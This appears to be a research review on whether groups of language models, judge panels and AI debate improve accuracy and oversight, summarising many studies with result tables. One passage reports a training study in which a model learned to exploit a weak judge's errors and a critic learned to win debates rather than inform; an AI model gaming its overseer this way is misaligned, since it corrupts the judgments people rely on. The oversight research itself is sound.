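Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, repeated the procedure with three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, until they agreed. On photographs of jars filled with plastic disks, the average of a group's three independent estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the agreed estimate by about 2.5. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion helped less. The individual models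 were also more accurate after the discussion, but adopting the group's average would have produced about half of that improvement.

The models then forecast 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup, knowing only the names of the teams. For each result, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the average of 12 agents' independent forecasts with the average of the four forecasts those agents agreed on in groups of three. The agreed forecasts were more accurate for 31 of the 44 results. The paper also reports much more extreme statistical significance, but those figures come from comparing thousands of random redraws of the same answers, so the count of results is better evidence.

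The agreed forecasts were about as accurate as a betting market whose odds reflected the teams' recent form. This is a modest achievement, because the market's favourite won 35 of the 44 matches and the independent forecasts weren't significantly worse than the market either.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested stronger models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. Three agents each made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and then revised their own. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better.

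| Group | Background facts | Before conferring | After conferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Split among them | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Split among them | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the gain for groups of different models given the same facts was statistically significant, and it wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for running four tests. It is also small. The typical probability that these groups gave to the actual outcome rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. We can learn little about pooling from the rows with split facts, because the extra facts didn't improve anyone's forecasts.

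Copies gained nothing from conferring in either study, although Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested copies only on the jars and on ratings of research papers. So the second prediction holds for groups of copies, but it seems to fail slightly for mixed groups, whose members gained from talking even when they had identical information. The chance to revise can't easily explain this gain, since the copies had it too. But neither study compared discussion with extra independent forecasts that used the same amount of compute, which would be the fairest comparison.

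The gain may also have come simply from the discussion moving the two weaker models towards the strongest, since Gemini's independent football forecasts were more accurate than the ones the mixed groups agreed on. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reply that nobody could have picked the best model in advance, because Gemini led on jars and football while Claude led on the research papers. That is a good reason to let mixed groups confer on an unfamiliar kind of question, but an organisation that makes hundreds of similar forecasts can score the old ones to find out which model to follow.

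### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models as judges, to grade essays or to compare two answers from other models. A panel of judges can vote or debate. The best-known result in favour of debate comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which compared a majority vote with a debate of up to ten rounds, using panels of seven copies of one model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the debate added to the vote.

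| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| Comparing answers (JudgeBench) | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench) | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |

Debate scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but it added only 0.2 points on average because its losses tended to be larger than its gains. Gemini, the strongest of the four models, improved on every benchmark. On JudgeBench, all seven judges on a panel usually agreed by the second round, whether they were right or wrong.

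These benchmarks have answer keys, however. In LLMBar's harder pairs, one response is right and the other only looks good. The benchmarks therefore test whether debate helps judges find a right answer, not whether it helps with matters of taste. Even when there is a right answer, debate doesn't reliably help. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models marked solutions as right or wrong with the correct answer in front of them. A vote among three good judges beat the best single judge by 0.06 points, and debate lowered accuracy in every version tested. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of a model checked claims against evidence, and results ranged from a gain of 8.5 points to a loss of 4.4 compared with a single judge, but that judge was a different version of the model.

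Laddha and colleagues also found that skill at marking answers right or wrong doesn't carry over to rating quality. Phi-4 was the best of their judges at marking, but it came ninth at rating whole conversations, measured against the scores of two much larger models. A developer who chooses a judge by its record on mathematics may therefore end up with a poor judge of essays.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested rating tasks where the only answer key was human opinion. Six models, from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.5-27B, scored 600 Korean essays and 700 article summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. In the debates, two copies of a model read each other's scores and reasons and revised four times, and the researchers averaged their final scores. Human graders gave the essays an average score of 3.49.

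| Who scored | Error on essays | Error on summaries | Average essay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 3.35 |
| Two neutral judges, after debate | 0.733 | 0.687 | 3.25 |
| A strict and a lenient judge, after debate | 0.935 | 0.813 | 2.90 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.884 | 2.73 |

Debate between neutral judges made no real difference on summaries and did some harm on essays. Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one did much more harm, because their final scores fell well below the midpoint between the scores that strict and lenient judges gave alone. Perhaps a strict judge has the easier case to make, since it can quote a clumsy sentence, while a lenient judge can only reply that the rest is fine. Errors grew larger still when the judges shared only their reasons and not their scores. Song and colleagues didn't test averaging independent scores from different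 models, the approach recommended in the second prediction.

Discussion did better on the paper-rating task in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' study. Mixed groups rated 100 submissions to a machine-learning conference, half accepted for a talk and half rejected. The ratings they agreed on matched the conference's decisions better than the average of their independent ratings did. As with football, one model's independent ratings did better still, this time Claude's.

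Some researchers measure whether judges are consistent, for instance whether they prefer the same answer when the order of the answers changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that combining verdicts from three different models made them more consistent on easier comparisons. The combined verdicts were inconsistent 6.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the best single member. In a weaker panel, the rate fell from 13.3% to 11.6%. Debate among copies of Qwen3-4B raised the rate from 12.9% to 33.4%. With a larger Qwen model, debate made verdicts less consistent on easy comparisons but more consistent on hard ones. Consistent judges can still share a bias, so these results are only indirect evidence about agreement with people.

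Agreement with people is hard to measure because researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one number and score the model against that. Suppose six people rate a text 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. The median is 2, so a model that answers 2 gets a perfect score, although none of the six gave the text a 2. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of ratings of software work. For nearly half of the messages describing programmers' changes, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

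Earlier comparisons had suggested that models outperform people on such disputed items. He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by scoring each human rater against the combined rating of the others. Overall, the best models from the original studies scored below people on all three sets. On disputed summaries of code, where GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than the human raters, a person who had no part in selecting the disputed items showed the same apparent advantage. Choosing items on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look unreliable, so any outsider looks better by comparison. Neither newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, nor two multi-agent methods consistently improved on the original judges.

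### What consensus leaves out

When people disagree about a question, agreement among models may be a sign that facts have been lost. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked what groups of agents lost on the way to agreement. The groups discussed 710 moral dilemmas on which human readers had disagreed and 1,044 contested issues from the news, each for three rounds. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. GPT-5 marked facts as critical if omitting them could change how someone understands the issue. The table shows how many of these critical facts at least one agent still mentioned in the last round, when all agents could read each other's messages.

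| Model | Moral dilemmas | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Agents lose some facts just by restating their views, but they lost many more when they discussed their views with each other. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents that wrote for three rounds without reading each other's messages lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% for agents that talked. General statements survived more often than details. In an example about basic income, the agents began with specific evidence and conditions and ended with broad claims that omitted them. The earlier messages still contained these details, so the loss matters most to someone who reads only the conclusion.

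The range of opinion also narrowed. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, compared with about half expected by chance. So the groups tended to drift back to the model's own view, even though the researchers had assigned opposing positions. A reader could easily mistake this drift for the result of weighing both sides.

Telling agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but not facts. On news issues, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for groups of three different GPT models. Most of that difference probably comes from including Gemini and Qwen, because groups using only GPT-4.1, only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 kept 56% on average. Mixing the three therefore seems to have added only about four points.

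The results don't include a comparison with human discussions of the same length, which would also drop facts. They do show that a consensus statement is a poor summary of a contested issue. A tally of independent positions, with the reasons for each, would preserve more information and use less compute. It still wouldn't show how people are divided, since the answers from several copies of a model mostly reflect that model's leanings.

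### Reasons for a human reader

A group's written reasons can be useful even when they don't improve its answer. Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi method with language models as both experts and facilitator, and compared panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 with human experts on the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. On one question about ransomware, the models' estimates differed systematically from the human ones. The averages alone would not have explained why, but the rationales showed that the question was ambiguous about what the estimate should take as given, and that the panels had interpreted it differently. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran the panels again and got consistent estimates.

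The study supports the rounds of revision less strongly. In its main accuracy test, panels predicted how often AI systems succeed at security tasks. The two models' predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, far better than simple guesses based on other systems' results. But those panels answered only once, so the test shows that averaging five estimates works well, not whether exchanging reasons helps.

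Written reasons also aren't always the real ones, as Batra and colleagues' test of early answers suggested. Lorenz and Fritz therefore removed information to see what the estimates depended on. Hiding the names of the AI systems eliminated most of the accuracy, while describing the security tests barely improved it. The panels were relying mainly on what they knew about each system's general ability, so their estimates may be less trustworthy for an unknown system.

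For this purpose, the most useful reasons are those agents write before they read each other's. Wan and colleagues' groups had raised nearly all the critical facts by then, and Shu's panels had voiced most of their dissent. Discussion can then focus on why particular estimates differ, with the original answers kept on record.

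## Does the same pattern hold when debate is used to oversee AI?

When debate is used for oversight, two models argue for opposing answers to help a judge who knows less than they do. The results follow the pattern of group discussion fairly closely. Debate helps when a debater can show the judge where an answer goes wrong. Otherwise, it adds little or does harm.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

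Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two agents, Alice and Bob, who advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether Bob is right about passports, rather than compare every destination in the world. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, one short exchange can stand in for all the arguments they could have had.

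Debate can help a judge find an error in a calculation too long to check directly. Suppose Alice claims to have counted the prime numbers below one billion, and her total is wrong. Bob asks her for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her first total, at least one of them is also wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one to split again. After about 30 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

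Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These problems need only a modest amount of memory but may take an extremely long time to solve. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect any real system to reach this limit.

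Their central claim, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, is therefore a claim about demonstrability. The honest debater has to find the false step and explain it, and the judge has to recognise the error. Irving and colleagues give the counterexample of a coin toss that the judge never sees, which no debate can settle. Finding the false step may also take too much computation. The original theory assumed an honest debater with exponentially large computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can win with far less computing power, even against an opponent with exponentially large power.

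A rough model shows why the same debate can help one judge and harm another. Let $f$ be the chance that the honest debater finds and explains the decisive error, $r$ the chance that the judge then recognises it, and $g$ the judge's accuracy when the error doesn't come across. The judge is right with probability $fr + (1-fr)g$. A judge who would be right with probability $u$ without any debate gains from it only if

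$$fr > \frac{u-g}{1-g}.$$

Suppose that misleading arguments lower the judge's accuracy by 15 percentage points whenever debate fails to expose the error. A judge who would otherwise guess, with $u = 0.5$ and $g = 0.35$, benefits from debate if $fr$ is above 23%. A judge who would be right 85% of the time without debate needs $fr$ to be above 50%. So debate has to expose errors much more reliably to help a judge who already knows a lot.

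### When the judge can't read the source

The best-known success of debate comes from a task where the judge knows almost nothing about the material. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 Turbo argue over two possible answers to each question about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those.

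| What the judge had | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% | 93% |

Most later studies use consultancy, the arrangement with one adviser, as a baseline. It resembles the ordinary situation in which an AI system defends its own answer. But Khan and colleagues made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so their version is easier for debate to beat than an adviser that says what it believes.

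Debate here works partly by pooling facts. The debaters can read a text that the judge can't, and each has a reason to quote the passages that the other leaves out. The quotation tool also lets the judge be sure that a quoted passage exists, which makes part of the argument demonstrable. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser, as the central claim predicts.

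*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides before four judges, some of them weaker models. On the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering unaided. But every judge did better still when it could read the article, so debate makes sense when the source is too long or too technical for the supervisor to read.

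### When the judge lacks skill instead

In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judges saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy was a weak baseline. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. Adding rounds had no significant effect.

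Elasky and colleagues tested much newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The "gain" column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

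| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

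In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The successful pairings therefore had both halves of demonstrability, and the other two had neither. With only five pairings, the experiment can't show which half matters more, and the successful pairings also used the most capable models. The first gain also depends on the prompt's wording, as it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

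Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. On code, replacing the critic with a second adviser didn't have the same effect, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals changed very few verdicts. For these tasks, the useful part of a debate seems to be a single check by a model better at finding errors than the judge.

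These experiments all used models that were already trained, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train them. During training, a model has many chances to learn what a particular judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's errors. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used an answer key.

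The critic learned to win debates rather than inform the judge. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. In early trials with no length limit, critics came to win almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

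Rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but they did help here when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. This evidence covers only mathematics, where being right is often the easiest way to win a debate. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefit carries over to work that nobody can check against an answer key.

### Judges who already have an opinion

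Human judges usually already have a view on the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played either two debaters or a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the debate or advice.

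| Judges | Two debaters | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that people with mainstream views ended up 15 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. For sceptics, the difference was under five points and not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The differences vary because a single adviser made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When an adviser argued for a wrong answer to people who had been right, only 49% of them kept the right answer. Debate therefore seems to have helped in large part by protecting people from a one-sided case. The study tested climate claims only with AI judges, so it doesn't show whether debate improves people's judgments about climate.

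Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with stronger debaters. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The participants started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so about half of the improvement would have appeared if reading a debate had merely made them give up their first answer and guess. Their final score was also only nine points above that of the people with one adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80 participants.

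The same study compared ways of combining the answers of several human judges. A vote after the debate, weighted by each judge's confidence, was right 65.3% of the time. In a separate condition, judges who had read a debate talked to each other for three to ten minutes, which did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

AI judges had less to gain because they already knew many of the facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o roughly unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results fit the rough model above, in which a judge who knows more needs a better debate to benefit, and a judge who can't recognise the decisive error is influenced only by the misleading arguments.

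Panels of AI judges failed in the same ways as multi-agent debate. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss a debate they had just read. In panels of three, the only judge with true beliefs gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while the only judge with false beliefs adopted it 18% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

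Panels of seven drawn from several models did better, improving from 58% to 64% through discussion. Those judges also had varied demographic profiles, so the mix of models may not be the reason. The study didn't test a plain vote among different models.

### How a judged debate differs from a group of peers

In a judged debate, an agent with the right answer can't give way to a majority, because it has an assigned side and only one opponent. The reward for winning also gives it what Laughlin and Ellis call the motivation to show why its answer is right.

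The same reward makes agreement less informative. Members of a group learn something when one of them changes sides, because that member had no reason to pretend, but a debater that can only win or lose has no reason to concede, so the judge learns nothing from its silence about a flaw in its own case. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the critic agree with the proposer. A critic trained with a reward for winning, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, may object to everything, and the judge then has to work out which objections matter.

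The judge also has a harder job than a member of a group. In a group, a second member who follows the argument can help the others understand it, but a single judge has no such help and usually knows less than both debaters. Having several judges vote separately can make up for some individual mistakes, as in Carro and colleagues' human panels, but it doesn't help when none of them can follow the argument.

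Neither incentives nor extra judges help if both debaters miss the same error. In most of these experiments, the two debaters are copies of one model. If that model can't tell that a step is false, the copy arguing against the answer can't point to the step, however strong its incentive to win. In the rough model, $f$ is then zero and the judge gets only weak objections. Elasky and colleagues found signs of this. Their critics' mistakes were mostly approving wrong solutions rather than inventing faults in right ones. A critic from another model family might notice more, but models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

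### Which oversight tasks suit which procedure?

Large pieces of work usually contain several kinds of task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science, which even an expert would find very difficult to judge directly. A supervisor can divide such a project into parts and treat each differently:

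| What the supervisor has to decide | Procedure that fits the evidence best |
|---|---|
| Does the summary match sources too long to read? | Debate, with a tool that verifies quotations |
| Does the code or a calculation contain an error? | One critique, if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks it |
| Which of two debaters made the better case? | A vote among several people who don't confer first |
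| How clear is the writing? | The average of several independent ratings |
| Was the project worth doing? | Neither a vote nor a debate is reliable |

The evidence for the row on writing is weaker than for the other rows, because few experiments have compared debate with independent ratings from different models as ways to judge quality.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied a judgment like the one in the last row. Ten AI safety researchers rated research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and models predicted which of two proposals a researcher preferred. The benchmark contains 92 pairs for which the researcher felt confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in the August 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

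These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also noted that the researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, so more careful reviewers might agree more often.

Before choosing the pairs for the benchmark, Baig and colleagues had the researchers rate proposals alone, discuss their disagreements with a partner and then revise their ratings. The table shows how often the researchers' preferences matched those of researchers from a different discussion.

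| Which judgments | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion is useful when combined with a confidence filter. But discussion didn't increase agreement overall, and the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Discussion may have helped researchers notice which of their opinions were firm more than it improved those opinions.

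A debate could settle only some of their disagreements. In 32% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, both had found the text confusing, or one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A critic can point out a misread sentence or a missed paper, and a judge can look it up. In another 44%, the researchers expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. No argument available at the time would prove either of them right.

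A vote helps here only if there are many reviewers. Suppose researchers would all share a preference if they judged perfectly, and each identifies it independently with probability $p$. Two of them then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 53% when $p$ is about 62%. A majority of five would identify the shared preference 72% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 90%. These estimates are generous, because 53% agreement is barely distinguishable from chance.

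Voting among models would probably help less, because their judgments seem to share a bias. Under the rubric, the models were not supposed to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but many gave this too much weight anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' agreement with the researchers rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Removing something that misleads every reviewer may therefore help more than adding reviewers. A supervisor can also have a critic correct factual misunderstandings first, then record the remaining judgments separately, with their reasons, instead of announcing a winner.

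## Can the right procedure be chosen before the task is attempted?

A supervisor who splits a project into parts has to choose a procedure for each part, usually before seeing how any of the procedures performs. Some task features are obvious from reading the task, such as whether a program could check the answer. Others, such as how often the agents make the same mistakes, appear only in a trial run. Research on people and on models suggests that the obvious features can rule out some bad choices, but choosing between procedures that seem about equally suitable requires a trial run.

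### Predicting when people do better in groups

In 2021, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues tested whether groups gain more from working together as a task becomes more complex. About 1,200 people assigned imaginary students to rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and some students couldn't be neighbours. The researchers made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and constraints, and changed nothing else. On complex problems, but not simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest of an equal number of people working alone, and more efficient than the most efficient of them. According to the University of Pennsylvania's short account of the study, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform …*, the groups' speed more than made up for a decline in the quality of their solutions. Someone who cared only about quality might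 still have preferred the best individual.

A smaller experiment seems to show the reverse. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of problem to individuals and to groups of three who talked over video. Individuals earned 94% of the possible points on both simple and complex problems, while groups earned 100% on simple ones and 90% on complex ones. The difference on complex problems narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers didn't measure time, where the earlier groups gained most, and the 21 participants in each group condition made up only seven groups.

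*The Task Space* covers far more tasks. Crowd workers rated 102 tasks from their descriptions, on features such as whether others would recognise a correct answer and whether group members could divide the work. Then 1,231 people did 20 of the tasks, alone or in groups of three or six, at three levels of difficulty. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of conditions but beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26%.

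The researchers fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the ratio of the group's score to the best individual's score on the other five. Its typical error was 0.28. A model that used traditional task categories had an error of 0.37, no better than ignoring the task. The most useful feature was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer, followed by how much creativity it needed. Making words from a set of letters and writing an advertisement are both creative, but groups had an advantage over their best member only when making words. Anyone can check that a word exists, but members can argue at length about whether an advertisement is appealing.

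Complexity was a less reliable guide. Small groups' advantage over the average individual grew in harder versions of the room problem but shrank in harder versions of Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions.

These predictions are too rough for close decisions. Their typical error is 0.28, so a group predicted to beat its best member by 10% could easily do worse than that member. The experiment compared discussion groups with people working alone, so its results can help someone decide whether to form a group, but not whether the group should vote, debate or follow an expert.

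### Better reasoning or better rules?

A developer working with a group of models can often choose between buying a stronger model and changing how the agents share and check evidence. Han (2026) compared these options directly in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* Han uses "institutions" to mean rules about who sees what, which reports count as evidence and how the group keeps its shared record.

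In one experiment, agents had to find the right answer among 12 candidates using 16 clue cards. A card might state that the answer is neither K nor E. No agent had enough cards to solve the problem alone. Each agent copied its clues into a structured record, a program compared the record with the original card, and the valid clues went into a shared table. A final agent read the table and answered. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

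| How the cards were dealt | Decisive clues covered | Tables that left only one possible answer | Group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 agents, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 agents, 4 cards each, no repeats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The group with the valid rules scored 58 percentage points higher than Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large. The larger model had the same cards and number of calls, but no shared table. It may reason better about the clues it sees, but it can't deduce clues it isn't given.

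In a second experiment, several reports repeated one conspicuous false cue. Voting, repeated sampling and open debate all preserved the error because each repetition looked like further support. Checking every report against the original record removed the error, and the small model then beat the unaided 70B model by 68 points. In a separate test, Han added one false but correctly formatted report to a fixed transcript. Checking that report against the record gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking only its format.

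Both experiments were artificial, and they gave the rules a large advantage because the program could compare each report with a complete, reliable source. Real projects often lack such a source. If the only source is another agent's memory, the same rule can check little more than the format.

### When the rules stop helping

Extra steps can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the rule itself, for example by giving the model more chances to think. Han therefore ran some rules in two versions. In one, the signal that the rule relied on was informative, and in the other it was broken. A rule that sends questions to the agent with the right credentials should help only if the credentials mean something. If $Y$ is accuracy, with $+$ for a working signal and $-$ for a broken one, the effect due to the signal is

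$$\Gamma = (Y^{+}_{\text{rule}} - Y^{+}_{\text{no rule}}) - (Y^{-}_{\text{rule}} - Y^{-}_{\text{no rule}}).$$

If a rule adds 30 points with meaningful credentials and 10 with meaningless ones, the credentials account for 20.

Han calculated $\Gamma$ for newer models on three tasks: keeping a record up to date, finding the relevant expert and dealing with dishonest reports. It was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all three, smaller than before for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still large for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude could apparently do the same work from the raw records, so a separate rule was redundant. But Han ran only ten trials per task and didn't repeat the clue-card or false-cue experiments with these models. A stronger model might recognize a repeated falsehood if it had the original records. The advantage of sharing split clues should last longer, since better reasoning doesn't supply missing facts.

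Rules also fail when nobody can check whether agents follow them. In a simulation with simple programmed agents, some of which had a motive to misreport, inspecting 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When inspections couldn't identify false reports, penalties of any size made no difference. The simulation shows how inspection could work, but not that language models need it. The study's Llama and Mistral agents never misreported in 2,400 decisions.

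Finding more relevant passages doesn't always produce more correct answers. On questions that required several linked facts, a graph of related names found 13.5 percentage points more of the relevant passages than a keyword search, but the gain in correct answers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A trained ranking model found more of the relevant passages than the graph did. When Han changed only how the same passages were presented, an ordinary ordered list led to 6.7 points more correct answers than the graph-style summary. A developer should therefore test the simplest way of presenting pooled facts before building anything elaborate.

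### Predicting the best arrangement of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to predict the right procedure for a task. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks where agents use tools over many steps. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every arrangement had the same computing budget. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed on five of the benchmarks.

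| Task | One agent | Debate among peers | Coordinator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

On the sixth benchmark, command-line work, a coordinator lowered the score from 34.4% to 27.8%.

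The two extreme results reflect whether agents could divide the work. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that depend on each other, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A coordinator gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although a single agent could see both. The team then used much of its fixed budget on messages.

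From these results, Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that takes features such as the number of tools, the capability of the language model and the score of a single agent. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 54% for a rule based only on capability and 20% for guessing. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. The model's predictions of success were weak for a benchmark left out entirely, which is the situation a developer with a new task faces. The full model explained 37% of the variation in scores on held-back data. A version with only capability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinated added very little.

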